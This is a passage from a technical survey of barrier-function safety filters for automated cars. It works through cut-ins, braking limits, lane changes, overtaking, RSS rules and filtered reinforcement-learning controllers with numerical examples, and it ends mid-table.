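With k = 0.1, a car that had always been under the filter would have started to slow at 110 m. The car in the worked case can be 65 m away and still at 30 m/s only if the filter has just come on or the leader has just appeared. This is why the cap there is as low as −2.25 m/s².

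An override that waits for the headway to fall to two seconds brakes too late for a stationary car. A barrier filter with k = 0.5 starts braking at 120 m and never needs more than 5.5 m/s², but the car must detect the obstacle from that distance. With k = 0.1, the car must detect it from 360 m. The filter will then also interfere with a lot of harmless driving, because it starts to slow the car while the gap is still 50 m above the minimum when the leader is only 5 m/s slower.

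### When the car starts outside the envelope

Forward invariance covers only a car that starts with a long enough headway, and another vehicle can instantly make the headway too short by cutting in. If h starts below zero, the same inequality describes a recovery in which the shortfall halves every 0.69/k seconds, which is 6.9 s for k = 0.1 and 1.4 s for k = 0.5. The inequality does not rule out a collision during the recovery.

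*Graceful Vehicle Collision Avoidance using a Second-Order Nonlinear Barrier Constraint* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2025) simulates such a collision. The ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when a vehicle at 10 m/s appears ahead. The minimum gap is 2 m plus two seconds of travel, k is 0.5, and the brakes have no limit. From an initial gap of 30 m the cars stay apart, but from 10 m they collide, even though h rises steadily towards zero as designed. Working through the formula shows why. The filter first brakes at 23 m/s², which lowers the required gap faster than the actual gap closes. The shortfall therefore shrinks and the filter brakes less, and after about 0.8 s the cars touch with the ego vehicle still 6 m/s faster.

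Moon and colleagues replace h with the ratio of the actual gap to the minimum gap, and make the required braking grow without bound as this ratio approaches zero. The car then recovers its headway gradually after a small breach, but brakes harder the closer it gets to contact. In simulation it avoided a collision from all the starting gaps. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026), they prove that, in general, an inner limit (here, contact) still holds after the outer one has been breached.

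In the 10 m case, no filter could keep a real car from colliding, because losing 20 m/s of closing speed within 10 m takes a deceleration of at least 20 m/s². The new formula initially requires about 560 m/s². Moon and colleagues add a braking limit to a later version of the controller, along with a slack term that relaxes the barrier condition if it conflicts with the limit. The new formula is still useful for smaller breaches, where the brakes are strong enough and the standard filter might release them too early.

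Other methods set a deadline for recovery. In *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026), a follower starts at h = −13.2 behind a slower leader that holds its speed. It returns to the envelope after 19.73 s without exceeding its braking limit. The standard condition with k = 0.1 guarantees only that the shortfall has shrunk to 1.8 by then. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) steers the same kind of headway function back to zero within 15 time units. These methods make recovery predictable, but 15 or 20 seconds is a long time to drive below a minimum meant to protect the follower if the leader brakes.

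### When the model is wrong

The derivation assumes that the car measures the gap and both speeds perfectly and accelerates exactly as commanded. If its acceleration exceeds the command by δ, h can settle at −T·δ/k instead of staying above zero. On a 10% descent that the software does not account for, δ is about 1 m/s². With T = 2 s, the gap could then settle 20 m below the minimum for k = 0.1, but only 2 m below it for k = 1. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves a bound of this form for a headway of 1.8 s. A larger k makes the filter more robust to errors in the model, but it also makes the car brake harder.

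Measurement errors require a larger margin. The 2023 review *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* describes filters that keep the estimated state inside the safety boundary by enough to cover the largest possible error. If the measured gap could be off by up to 1 m and the ego vehicle's measured speed by up to 0.5 m/s, a two-second headway limit needs an extra 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 m of gap.

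Delay also invalidates the proof, but often does little harm. Suppose the ego vehicle follows at 30 m/s with exactly two seconds of headway, the leader starts to brake at 8 m/s², and the filter responds half a second late. The gap shrinks by 1 m in that time, so h falls to −1 m. The car has left its envelope but still has 59 m in which to brake, so treating every breach of a headway limit as a near miss would overstate the danger.

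### When the leader changes

The function h contains only one gap, and the proof requires that gap to change continuously, but it jumps when the car gets a new leader. *Barrier Function Overrides* uses a separate barrier function for the leader in each of two lanes and combines the two functions, so a car may change lanes only while it keeps a safe distance from both leaders.

### When the brakes have a limit

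On the boundary, where h is zero, the cap is minus the closing speed divided by T. If a car on the boundary approaches a stationary car at 30 m/s, a two-second filter therefore requires −30/2 = −15 m/s². Tyres on dry asphalt provide roughly half of that, so braking cannot keep the car inside the envelope, even though the boundary counts as inside by definition.

A car with braking limit b can stay on the boundary behind a leader at constant speed only if the closing speed is at most T·b, which is 12 m/s for T = 2 s and b = 6 m/s². Ordinary following is much less demanding. If both cars start at the same speed and the leader brakes, the filter requires a deceleration that approaches the leader's but never exceeds it. A car with equally good brakes and no delay can therefore keep a two-second headway until it stops.

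The barrier condition depends only on the present instant, so it gives no warning of a situation that the brakes cannot handle. The 2023 review therefore calls filters that use it myopic, and gives a cruise-control example with a headway of 1.8 s and braking limited to 0.25 g, about 2.5 m/s². The standard filter reaches the braking limit after 5.9 s and the car leaves the envelope. A filter designed around the limit starts to brake at 2.9 s and keeps the car inside.

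Ames and colleagues encountered the problem in their first simulation in 2014. The car starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a leader travelling at 13.89 m/s (50 km/h), and its target speed is 24 m/s. With the headway filter alone, it exceeds its 0.3 g limits on both acceleration and braking. These limits are for comfort and are well below what the tyres can do.

They solved it by shrinking the safe set to those situations from which permitted braking is enough. If the ego vehicle brakes at b until it matches the leader's constant speed, the gap shrinks by (v − v_L)²/(2b). They therefore required

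gap ≥ 1.8·v + (v − v_L)²/(2b)

whenever the ego vehicle is faster. With this requirement the simulated car began to brake earlier, kept a longer distance and stayed within 0.3 g. The extra term is modest behind a leader of similar speed. At 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s it adds about 4 m to the 54 m that 1.8 s requires. Behind a stationary car it adds 153 m, for a total of 207 m.

This set is smaller than necessary because it requires a gap suited to the original speed even after the car has slowed down. It also assumes that the leader never brakes. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues removes both simplifications. It finds the smallest starting gap that keeps the headway from dropping below the minimum on the way to a standstill, assuming each car brakes as hard as its limit allows. Their *Supplemental material for "Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs"* derives a simpler,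 more cautious alternative case by case and proves that full permitted braking always satisfies its barrier condition, so the filter always has a command that is both safe and possible.

In this example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², the leader can brake at 8 m/s², and the minimum headway is two seconds. The table compares the plain headway limit, the smallest gap from which the ego vehicle can maintain that headway with its limited brakes, and the braking-distance margin with a reaction time of 0.5 s.

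| Leader's speed | Plain two-second limit | Two seconds with limited brakes | Braking-distance margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 60 m | 34 m |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 62 m | 65 m |
| Stationary | 60 m | 87 m | 90 m |

With the stationary leader, the ego vehicle stops in 75 m, 12 m short of the leader. The formula assumes no reaction delay. A delay of half a second at 30 m/s would add 15 m to the stopping distance.

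The corrected headway limit thus behaves like a plain headway when the speeds are similar, and much like a braking-distance margin when the leader is slow. Uncertain brakes are the best reason to choose headway as the limit, but a guarantee that holds with real brakes needs both cars' braking strength as inputs. If an engineer overestimates the ego vehicle's brakes on a wet road, the proof fails just as it would for the braking-distance formula. Headway still leaves a larger reserve than that formula in steady following.

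In 2016 Ames and colleagues said that how to construct such sets for other kinds of system with limited inputs was an open problem. The 2023 review gives systematic methods for some of them, and *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) uses the cruise-control solution as the starting point for another. For one car behind one leader, the engineer can use the 2016 formulas. A filter that omits them may still work well in traffic moving at a nearly uniform speed, but its proof does not cover a car approaching the back of a motorway queue.

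## Why one leader in one lane is not enough

The proofs in the previous section hold for a single lane. They assume that the ego vehicle always has the same leader and that the gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two speeds. They also assume that danger comes only from ahead, so braking is always a safe response. A cut-in replaces the leader and shortens the gap instantly. A lane change by the ego vehicle does the same and adds danger from behind. Overtaking on a two-way road adds oncoming vehicles.

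### When another car cuts in

Gunter, Nice and colleagues fitted a headway filter to a Toyota RAV4 in *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*. They set T = 2 s to match the two-second rule and k = 0.1 per second based on earlier papers and what drivers found comfortable. These settings show what the filter formula does after a cut-in.

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and another car moves in 12 m ahead, a headway of 0.4 s. The minimum gap is 60 m, so h drops to −48 m. This shortfall contributes 0.05 × (−48) = −2.4 m/s² to the cap on acceleration. The rest of the cap depends on the other car's speed. If that car travels at 35 m/s, it adds 5/2 = 2.5 m/s², so the cap is +0.1 m/s² and the controller can hold its speed. If it travels at 20 m/s, it adds −10/2 = −5 m/s², so the cap is −7.4 m/s², which requires braking close to the limit of the tyres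 on dry asphalt.

| Entrant's speed | Cap on acceleration | Smallest gap afterwards | Gap needed with real brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m/s | +0.1 m/s² | 12 m | any |
| 30 m/s | −2.4 m/s² | 12 m | any |
| 25 m/s | −4.9 m/s² | 8.7 m | 4.6 m |
| 20 m/s | −7.4 m/s² | 2.4 m | 13.3 m |
| 18 m/s | −8.4 m/s² | contact | 18 m |

The entrant holds its speed in every row. In the third column, the ego vehicle is assumed to follow the cap exactly, with no delay and no limit on braking. The last column shows the gap a car needs at the cut-in if it reacts in 0.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². A headway of 0.4 s is therefore safe behind the two fastest entrants if they do not brake, but too short for a real car behind the two slowest.

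In the last row the cars collide even though the filter's braking is unlimited. Braking steadily at 7 m/s² from the start would stop the gap from shrinking with 1.7 m left. The filter starts at 8.4 m/s² but eases off too soon, as in the collision that Moon and colleagues simulated, because h rises even as the gap closes. At contact at 20 m/s, h = 0 − 2 × 20 = −40 m, an improvement on −48 m.

Gunter and Work (2022), in *Safe driving with control barrier functions in mixed autonomy traffic*, showed that the usual headway barrier cannot guarantee that a car avoids a collision after another vehicle cuts in. They add a second barrier that keeps the distance itself above zero, and a simple rule for switching between the two. With both barriers, the car avoids a collision and its headway returns to the intended value over time. They also give criteria for choosing the constants so that the car does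 not amplify disturbances in the traffic behind it.

The second barrier's cap depends on the leader's acceleration, so it loses the main convenience of headway. The barrier also cannot increase the car's maximum braking. In the 20 m/s row, a car with a half-second reaction time and maximum braking of 6 m/s² still hits the entrant at a closing speed of 4 m/s.

Many cut-ins are much less dangerous than the headway suggests. For the entrant at 30 m/s, the 12 m gap is too short at first, because the braking-distance margin for two cars at that speed was 34 m in the earlier example with unequal brakes. But after three seconds of filtered braking, the ego vehicle has slowed to 27 m/s and the gap has grown to 18 m, slightly more than the margin for the new speeds. The headway is then only 0.7 s, and it takes 28 s to reach 1.9 s. For most of that time, the car is outside its envelope but has enough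 room to stop if the leader brakes hard.

The gap can also increase suddenly. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) describes a leader that swerves into the next lane and exposes an object in the road. Suppose the ego vehicle is following 60 m behind a leader, both at 30 m/s, and the leader moves aside to reveal a stationary car 80 m ahead of the ego vehicle. The value of h rises from 0 to 20 m, which puts the ego vehicle further inside its envelope. But the ego vehicle needs 90 m to stop, so it will hit the stationary car at about 11 m/s. A filter that checks only for a negative h would not detect the danger. The barrier condition would require 14 m/s² of braking, which is impossible.

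### The gaps in a lane change

A car changing lanes has to watch the new leader and the vehicle behind in the target lane, as well as its old leader until the car has left the old lane. If the car slows down to fit in, it also affects the vehicle behind it in the old lane. On a three-lane road, another vehicle may be heading for the same space from the far side.

The gap needed to the vehicle behind in the target lane depends on that vehicle's speed. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s and changes lanes 30 m ahead of another car. If the other car also travels at 25 m/s, its headway stays at 1.2 s. If it travels at 35 m/s, its headway is 0.9 s and the gap shrinks by 10 m every second. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at a moderate 3 m/s² needs 10 + 10²/6 = 27 m to avoid contact, so 30 m is barely enough. At 45 m/s, a speed that some drivers reach on German motorways,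 the needed gap is 87 m. Vehicle regulations use a similar formula for automated lane changes.

A headway filter cannot protect this gap by controlling the ego vehicle's speed alone. For the car behind, the barrier function is h_r = gap − T·v_r, where v_r is that car's speed, and its rate of change is

ḣ_r = v − v_r − T·a_r

The barrier condition contains the other driver's acceleration a_r but not the ego vehicle's, so it sets no direct limit on the ego vehicle's throttle or brakes. Braking also shrinks the gap. The ego vehicle can reliably control only whether it crosses the lane line.

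Keeping two seconds both ahead and behind also requires a large gap. At 30 m/s, a 5 m car needs 60 m ahead, 60 m behind and its own length, 125 m in all. Traffic that follows the two-second rule leaves only 60 m between vehicles, so a car that had to keep both margins could never change lanes unless another vehicle made room.

*Decentralized Vehicle Coordination and Lane Switching without Switching of Controllers*, by Frauenfelder, Wiltz and Dimarogonas, presents a controller in which other cars do make room. The ego vehicle tracks six neighbours, one ahead and one behind in its own lane and in each adjacent lane. Of its seven barriers, one keeps an ordinary headway to the leader, four limit how far the car may move sideways, depending on the gaps to the vehicles in the adjacent lanes, and two keep a distance from the vehicles ahead in those lanes. None concerns the car directly behind, which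 has to keep its own distance.

The barriers take effect gradually, which avoids a sudden jump in the required gap. A vehicle ahead in the next lane starts to affect the gap when the two cars are about 0.9 of a lane width apart sideways. At half a lane width, the ego vehicle must keep at least 90% of the full safety distance, and at 0.3 of a lane width it must keep all of it. This is one answer to Green's question about when the vehicle in the new lane becomes the leader.

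The same rule creates space behind the ego vehicle. When the ego vehicle moves to the edge of its lane, the car behind in the target lane has to treat it as a vehicle ahead and drop back. Once the gap between them reaches 90% of the safety distance for the rear car's speed, the ego vehicle may move to the middle of the new lane. The simulated cars used a time constant of 0.9 s, which corresponds to 27 m at 30 m/s. If the clear gap is 27 m at both ends, the lane change needs 59 m, which just fits between two vehicles that are two seconds apart.

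The proof holds only if every neighbour follows the same rule, which human drivers need not do. It also assumes the car can change speed instantly, with no time needed for braking. Where no vehicle is in sensor range, the controller assumes one is just beyond it. This precaution is sensible, but it does not protect against a driver in range who closes the gap during the lane change.

*Safety-Critical Lane-Change Control for CAV Platoons in Mixed Autonomy Traffic* (2023) uses a safety margin that combines a headway of slightly more than one second with a term for closing speed. In one simulation, a connected automated car starts to move into the middle lane just as a human-driven car cuts into the same space from the other side at 27 m/s. The automated car can no longer satisfy its barriers, so it returns to its own lane and completes the change after the other car has settled. It can return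 only if no other car has filled the space it left.

*Safe Optimal Interactions Between Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Li, Cassandras and Xiao, 2023) presents a controller that estimates how each human-driven car moves during the manoeuvre and recalculates the safe commands when certain events occur. It does not assume that human drivers cooperate or that their behaviour is known in advance. The safety guarantee depends instead on the estimate being accurate, which is a more realistic assumption but still hard to meet when a driver suddenly accelerates.

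### Overtaking on a motorway

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 33 m/s (119 km/h) and comes up behind a truck at 22 m/s (79 km/h). With T = 2 s and k = 0.1, the filter starts to brake at a gap of 66 + 11/0.1 = 176 m, when a collision is still 16 s away. By the time the gap is 60 m, the filter has slowed the car to 23.6 m/s, less than 2 m/s faster than the truck. The car would then have to regain its speed before overtaking.

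Without the filter, a car still travelling at 33 m/s when the gap is 60 m would hit the truck in 5.5 s if it stayed in its lane. Moving over by a lane width of 3.7 m takes 2 × √3.7 = 3.8 s if the car accelerates sideways at a gentle 1 m/s² over the first half of the distance and decelerates at the same rate over the second half. The car would then be in the next lane, still 18 m behind the truck.

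Even if the truck brakes at 5 m/s² just as the lane change starts, the manoeuvre has a margin of about 1.1 s. The gap would close in 3.2 s, and the car needs about 2.1 s to move clear of the truck. This assumes that both vehicles start in the middle of the lane, so that a car 1.8 m wide must move 2.15 m sideways to clear a truck 2.5 m wide. At 60 m the driver or controller could also still stay behind the truck, because braking at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 s requires 59 m. As the lane change continues, the car can no longer rely on braking and depends on the free lane instead.

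If a filter that ignores steering came on 60 m from the truck with the car still at 33 m/s, it would cap acceleration at −5.8 m/s² and brake hard during the lane change. That would use up grip the car needs for steering and shorten the gap to any vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane. If the filter instead ignored the truck whenever the controller signalled a lane change, the learned controller could switch off its own protection. A better filter would check that the car can still avoid the truck either by braking or by changing lanes.

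The barrier function h contains only the present gap and speed, so it cannot express a rule for returning to the original lane that depends on what the car did earlier. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) translates China's overtaking rule into temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over a sequence of moments. In this translation, when the car crosses back to the right, its indicator must have been on for at least three seconds and it must be more than a safe distance from the overtaken vehicle. Checking the indicator condition requires a record of the car's past actions.

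Liu and colleagues instead check a planned path against the rule. The learned controller proposes a target position, and the system works out a path to it. If that path breaks the rule, a rule-based planner chooses another one. The method can cover a whole overtaking manoeuvre, but it assumes accurate output from a module that predicts what the surrounding traffic will do.

### Overtaking into oncoming traffic

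On a two-way road, the ego vehicle and an oncoming car approach each other at the sum of their speeds. If both travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and are 250 m apart, the time to collision is 250/50 = 5 s. The time headway uses only the ego vehicle's speed, so it is 10 s, twice the time available.

Braking is also not enough when a car is overtaking in the oncoming lane, because stopping there leaves it in the way of oncoming traffic. It has to complete the manoeuvre or get back behind the vehicle it was overtaking. The single-lane braking-distance proofs end once the car has stopped without contact, because it has then dealt with the danger ahead.

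Bauske and Fleig (2025), in *You Shall Not Pass*, add up the distance an overtaking car travels:

distance = L₁ + L₂ + both vehicle lengths + distance covered by the slower vehicle

where L₁ is the gap before overtaking and L₂ the gap afterwards. Suppose the ego vehicle overtakes a 15 m truck travelling at 15 m/s. Two seconds at the ego vehicle's speed makes L₁ = 50 m, and two seconds at the truck's speed makes L₂ = 30 m. With a 5 m ego vehicle, it has to gain 100 m on the truck, which takes 10 s at a speed difference of 10 m/s. It travels 250 m in that time. An oncoming car at 25 m/s covers another 250 m, so the ego vehicle needs 500 m of clear road when it starts.

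According to Bauske and Fleig, radar and lidar in current cars reach about 200 m and cameras about 250 m, but safe overtaking can require up to 900 m. Even with one-second gaps, the car in the example would need 300 m. Bauske and Fleig know of no commercial system that helps drivers overtake on rural roads.

The requirement is easier to meet if the car can still abandon the manoeuvre. Bauske and Fleig treat the car as committed once the centres of the two vehicles are level. From there, the ego vehicle in the example has to gain another 40 m, which takes 4 s and needs 200 m of clear road, a distance within camera range. But a car that relies on this must be able to drop back at any earlier point, and another vehicle may have filled the space behind the truck by then.

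Once a second, their assistant uses speeds, accelerations and a three-dimensional map to predict where the vehicles will be level and how much road will be visible from there. If that is too little, it warns the driver not to overtake. It does not try to detect oncoming cars at long range, so no warning means only that the view is long enough, and the driver still has to check that the road is clear. In a simulator study with 25 people, the predictions were sometimes wrong and depended heavily on the assumptions about how drivers accelerate. For an automated car, the equivalent limit would forbid overtaking wherever the visible road is too short, however long the headway to the truck.

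### When danger needs closeness in both directions

RSS, the Mobileye model, handles several lanes by adding a sideways distance. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both along the road and across it. A truck 10 m ahead in the next lane, or a car alongside, is therefore not a danger if it is far enough to the side.

The formula for the sideways distance resembles the one for following. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the reaction time and then brake their sideways motion. For two cars that start without any sideways speed,

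d_lat = μ + 2·[½·a·ρ² + (a·ρ)²/(2b)]

where μ is a fixed margin, ρ is the reaction time, a is the greatest sideways acceleration during it, and b is the sideways braking afterwards. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, in *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, use μ = 0.1 m, ρ = 0.1 s, a = 4 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². The result is a distance of 0.22 m.

With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the same formula requires a sideways gap of 3.1 m. Two cars 1.8 m wide in the middle of adjacent 3.7 m lanes are 1.9 m apart, so every car alongside would count as dangerous. To fit these lanes, the cars must react within 0.39 s or the assumed sideways acceleration must be lower. The rule therefore solves the overtaking problem only with suitable parameters, which, like the leader's assumed braking strength, describe what other drivers might do.

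RSS also handles a cut-in differently from a headway filter. Mobileye makes the entering driver responsible for not cutting in recklessly, but the ego vehicle still has to respond. In the example where a car enters at 30 m/s with a gap of 12 m, an RSS car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² restores its braking-distance margin after another 0.7 s, provided it does not accelerate first and the entrant holds its speed. By then it has slowed to 26 m/s. The headway filter took almost three seconds to restore the same margin, but never braked harder than 2.4 m/s². The RSS car is exposed for less time, but the driver behind it faces sharper braking.

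RSS also gives a different guarantee from a single-lane headway proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. They point out that a car surrounded by other vehicles cannot rule out a crash, because any of them could drive into it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure that the ego vehicle never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Accidents disappear entirely only if every road user follows the model. The single-lane proof avoids this difficulty by leaving out the surrounding vehicles.

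### Steering round the obstacle

Mobileye's fifth rule requires a car to avoid a crash by an evasive manoeuvre if it can do so without causing another. De Iaco and colleagues calculated how much room this takes. In their calculation, the car swerves at constant speed, steering first one way and then the other, with a sideways acceleration of at most 2 m/s². The gap must cover the distance the car travels before it is far enough to the side.

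Steering round a stationary car takes about 1.5 s at motorway speed, with the assumed car dimensions and a lane width of 3.7 m. This time hardly depends on speed, so the distance needed grows in proportion to speed. Adding half a second to react gives a constant headway of about two seconds. At 30 m/s, that is a gap of about 60 m, which is just long enough to steer round the car but too short to stop, which takes 90 m.

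De Iaco and colleagues found that swerving reduced the required gap by 28–64% at 15 m/s and by 65–79% at 20 m/s, depending on the speed of the vehicle ahead. The reductions look large because the comparison car brakes at only 2 m/s², a comfortable rate. They note that stronger braking raises the speed above which swerving takes less distance than braking. That speed is 8 m/s when the car brakes at 2 m/s² and roughly 19 m/s (68 km/h) at 6 m/s², so swerving saves little distance in town if the brakes are good.

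The calculation uses a simplified car model without tyre slip. At speeds up to 15 m/s, its swerve distances were within 8% of those from a more detailed model with tyres when both were limited to comfortable accelerations.

The shorter gap depends on a free adjacent lane or shoulder. The proof also assumes a car never brakes while it swerves and never returns after moving over. It covers one pair of vehicles at a time, so it does not rule out a collision with a third one approaching from behind in the next lane. An override could use a swerve as an emergency option when the sensors show the lane is free, but a car that always followed at the shorter gap would have no escape in dense traffic.

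### Barriers that remain solvable

A filter can also control steering and braking together, with a barrier for every neighbour and for both edges of the lane. But as in a single lane, the usual barrier condition takes too little account of future states. It may let the car reach a state in which no available combination of steering and braking satisfies every barrier, so the optimisation has no solution. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) reports that one existing filter responds with an emergency stop, which is not guaranteed to be safe.

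Their own filter tests every command against a fallback. Every 0.1 s, it predicts what would happen if all vehicles braked as hard as possible and steered along their routes until they stopped. The smallest clearance during this prediction, minus a required minimum, is the car's reserve. The filter accepts a command only if the next prediction leaves at least a fixed fraction of that reserve.

If the reserve is not negative now, braking along the route keeps it from becoming negative. This fallback is therefore always an acceptable command, so the filter always has a solution. The filter searches for the acceptable command closest to the one the learned controller chose, and uses the fallback if the search fails.

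The prediction treats vehicles as rectangles that turn as they steer. Many earlier filters used circles or ellipses, which waste space in narrow lanes. The required clearance is only 10 cm to another vehicle and 2 cm to the edge of the lane. Each vehicle broadcasts its position, motion and route once per step and calculates its own command. The filter splits each pair's permitted loss of clearance, giving the larger share to the vehicle approaching the other, which in car-following is the car behind.

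In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection at up to 50 km/h, the filter prevented every collision by the learned controllers. It also worked on road layouts the controllers had not trained on. In a test using recorded traffic of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, the filtered controllers reduced the median travel time by 14% without a collision.

These results require all vehicles to run the filter and exchange data reliably and without delay. The fallback assumes that a follower brakes in the same step as its leader, so the required spacing leaves out the reaction time that the two-second rule was meant to cover. The cars must also move exactly as the model predicts, and the proof covers only the moments at which the filter runs.

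It also assumes that a vehicle that appears later does not make a collision unavoidable, which excludes the worst cut-ins. If a car at 20 m/s enters 12 m ahead of one at 30 m/s and both then brake at 6 m/s², the faster car needs 42 m more to stop than the slower one, but the gap is only 12 m, so they collide. The filter can keep a solution available only if one existed when the other car arrived.

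## Simulations of learned controllers following one vehicle

Headway limits were designed for following a single vehicle. In simulation, researchers can train the same controller with and without a limit and compare the results. The limit can prevent crashes while it is active and can also change what the controller learns. Most of the published evidence is about this effect on learning.

### A safety cage during training

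The clearest example with a time headway is a 2021 experiment in which Kuutti and colleagues trained neural networks by reinforcement learning to follow one leader on a straight road. The network received the car's speed and acceleration, its speed difference from the leader and the headway 25 times a second, and each time returned one number for the throttle or brake. The leader drove at 17–40 m/s and changed speed gently, except about once an hour, when it made an emergency stop or slowdown at 3–6 m/s². The friction coefficient varied from 0.4 to 1.0 between drives.

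The reward was highest at a headway of 2 s, above the 1.6 s at which the safety cage began to take effect. The cage, described earlier, requires more braking as the headway falls from 1.6 s to 0.5 s or the time to collision falls from 2.5 s to 1.0 s.

The network lost 0.1 points for every time step in which it breached the cage. A near-perfect five-minute drive earned about 7,500 points over 7,500 steps, so the penalty was about a tenth of what the network could earn in that step.

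During 5,000 training drives, a network without the cage crashed 30 times, while one with the cage never crashed. This is the experiment's only direct evidence that an active cage protects the car, and it comes from a simplified simulation in which a second neural network predicted how the car would respond to the pedals. The caged network also reached its best performance sooner, especially with the penalty, but all versions eventually earned similar rewards.

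The final tests were 120 drives of up to five minutes each in IPG CarMaker, a more detailed driving simulator. Kuutti and colleagues also tested smaller networks, with a single layer of 50 neurons and deliberately poor settings. They switched the cage off for all of these tests.

| Network | Cage during training | Crashes in 120 drives | Shortest headway | Mean headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | No | 0 | 1.53 s | 2.02 s |
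| Larger | Yes | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.02 s |
| Smaller | No | 120 | 0 s | 1.31 s |
| Smaller | Yes | 0 | 0.79 s | 2.03 s |

Training with the cage made the largest difference for the small networks. The one trained without it crashed in every drive, while the one trained with it never crashed. The cage was off during these drives, so the results show that training with it made the small network a better driver, but they don't show that an active cage would have prevented the 120 crashes. The small network trained with the cage still needed one, because at its shortest headway of 0.79 s, the cage would have required 0.71 of full braking.

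Training with the cage benefits the larger networks only slightly. The larger network trained with it always kept a headway above 1.6 s, so the headway rule would never have intervened. However, ten hours of driving included only about ten emergency brakings, and the 0.16 s difference between the two networks' shortest headways, each from a single moment, could easily be chance.

The shortest gap in metres was actually smaller with cage training, at 13.4 m, than without it, at 15.3 m. Since the headway never fell below 1.69 s, the 13.4 m gap must have occurred at 8 m/s or less, well below the leader's normal speeds, so it is little evidence of how the controller follows at motorway speed.

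Kuutti and colleagues also trained a second learned controller to drive the leader, rewarding it for making the headway as short as possible. Both larger networks kept a safe distance from this leader. The small network trained without the cage kept crashing. The small network trained with the cage avoided crashes but came closer when the leader was allowed to drive more slowly, at 12–30 m/s. This test is harder than ordinary traffic, and its results support the conclusion that cage training helps a weak controller most.

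### A barrier in a line of five cars

Two years earlier, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined reinforcement learning with a control barrier function. They simulated five cars in a line and trained the fourth to save fuel in congested traffic. This car received the position, speed and acceleration of all the others by radio. Its reward included a penalty for any gap of 3 m or less, and the barrier enforced a minimum gap of 2 m.

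The filter used a crude model of the car that left out a drag term. A statistical method estimated the model's error and a range of uncertainty from driving data, and the filter allowed for the worst case in that range. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability.

With the barrier, the gap never fell below the minimum. Without it, almost all trials included collisions, even late in training. Cheng and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. With one, the barrier also made learning faster and the final controller better. The other never learned to drive well, with or without the barrier, but the barrier still kept the car safe. This is strong evidence that with a filter, safety need not depend on successful learning, which is the main reason to use one.

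The paper's 2 m limit does not grow with speed, so it is not evidence for a time headway, although a graph in the paper labels the distance between cars "headway". At 20 m/s, 2 m is a headway of 0.1 s, whereas two cars with equal brakes need 10 m if the follower reacts in half a second. Such a short gap can work in a simulation where the car knows its neighbours' accelerations, but it would be reckless on a road.

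Later work has also put learning inside a headway filter. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a cruise controller with a minimum headway of 1.8 s that learns the car's unknown resistance to motion as it drives. The learned part is a model of the car, not a driving policy. A filter without this estimate has to add a margin for the worst possible resistance, so it restricts the car more than necessary.

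### Putting the barrier into the reward

A filter corrects an unsafe command but does not by itself train the controller to stop issuing it, so recent work also uses the barrier condition as a training signal. The best figures for driving come from junctions, where each car has several others to avoid.

In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) penalized only commands that violated the barrier condition. The penalty grew with the size of the violation, up to a maximum of 1. At a simulated four-way intersection, they compared this with rewards based on distance and on time to collision. A policy gained a point for each car that got through, lost one for each collision, and lost a small amount for rough driving.

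| Safety reward | Mean score over all settings | Score at best setting | Filter correction at best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column measures how strongly a safety filter would have had to correct the commands had one been active. The barrier reward's wide lead in mean score largely reflects how sensitive the other two rewards are to their settings. A well-tuned time-to-collision reward does nearly as well, so the barrier reward's main advantage is that it needs less tuning.

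The condition's time horizon matters more. The filter that Xu and colleagues built for roundabouts and intersections checks whether all cars could still brake to a standstill without contact. Without any filter, controllers trained with this check as a reward collided 0.05 times per kilometre on their training road layout. The rate was 0.86 with a time-to-collision reward and 0.71 with a barrier condition that covers only the next step. The one-step reward helped little because it penalises a command only when a violation is imminent, and by then braking may no longer be enough.

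The improvement did not reduce traffic flow much, although the safer cars drove more slowly during training. The controllers still had 0.05 collisions per kilometre, or one every 20 km, and the rate rose to 0.59 on a layout not used in training. They therefore need a safety filter for use on the road.

### How a filter changes what the controller learns

A filter can turn a slightly unsafe command and a very unsafe one into the same action. In the earlier worked example, a headway filter capped acceleration at −2.25 m/s². Under that cap, commands for steady speed and full acceleration result in the same braking and, unless the reward includes a penalty, the same reward. When the rewards are the same, training does not favor the milder command or teach the network to brake.

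Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured the effect with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared training with a barrier filter, with a penalty for commands that violated the barrier condition or differed from the filtered command, with both, and with neither. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Filter on in test | Filter off in test |
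|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
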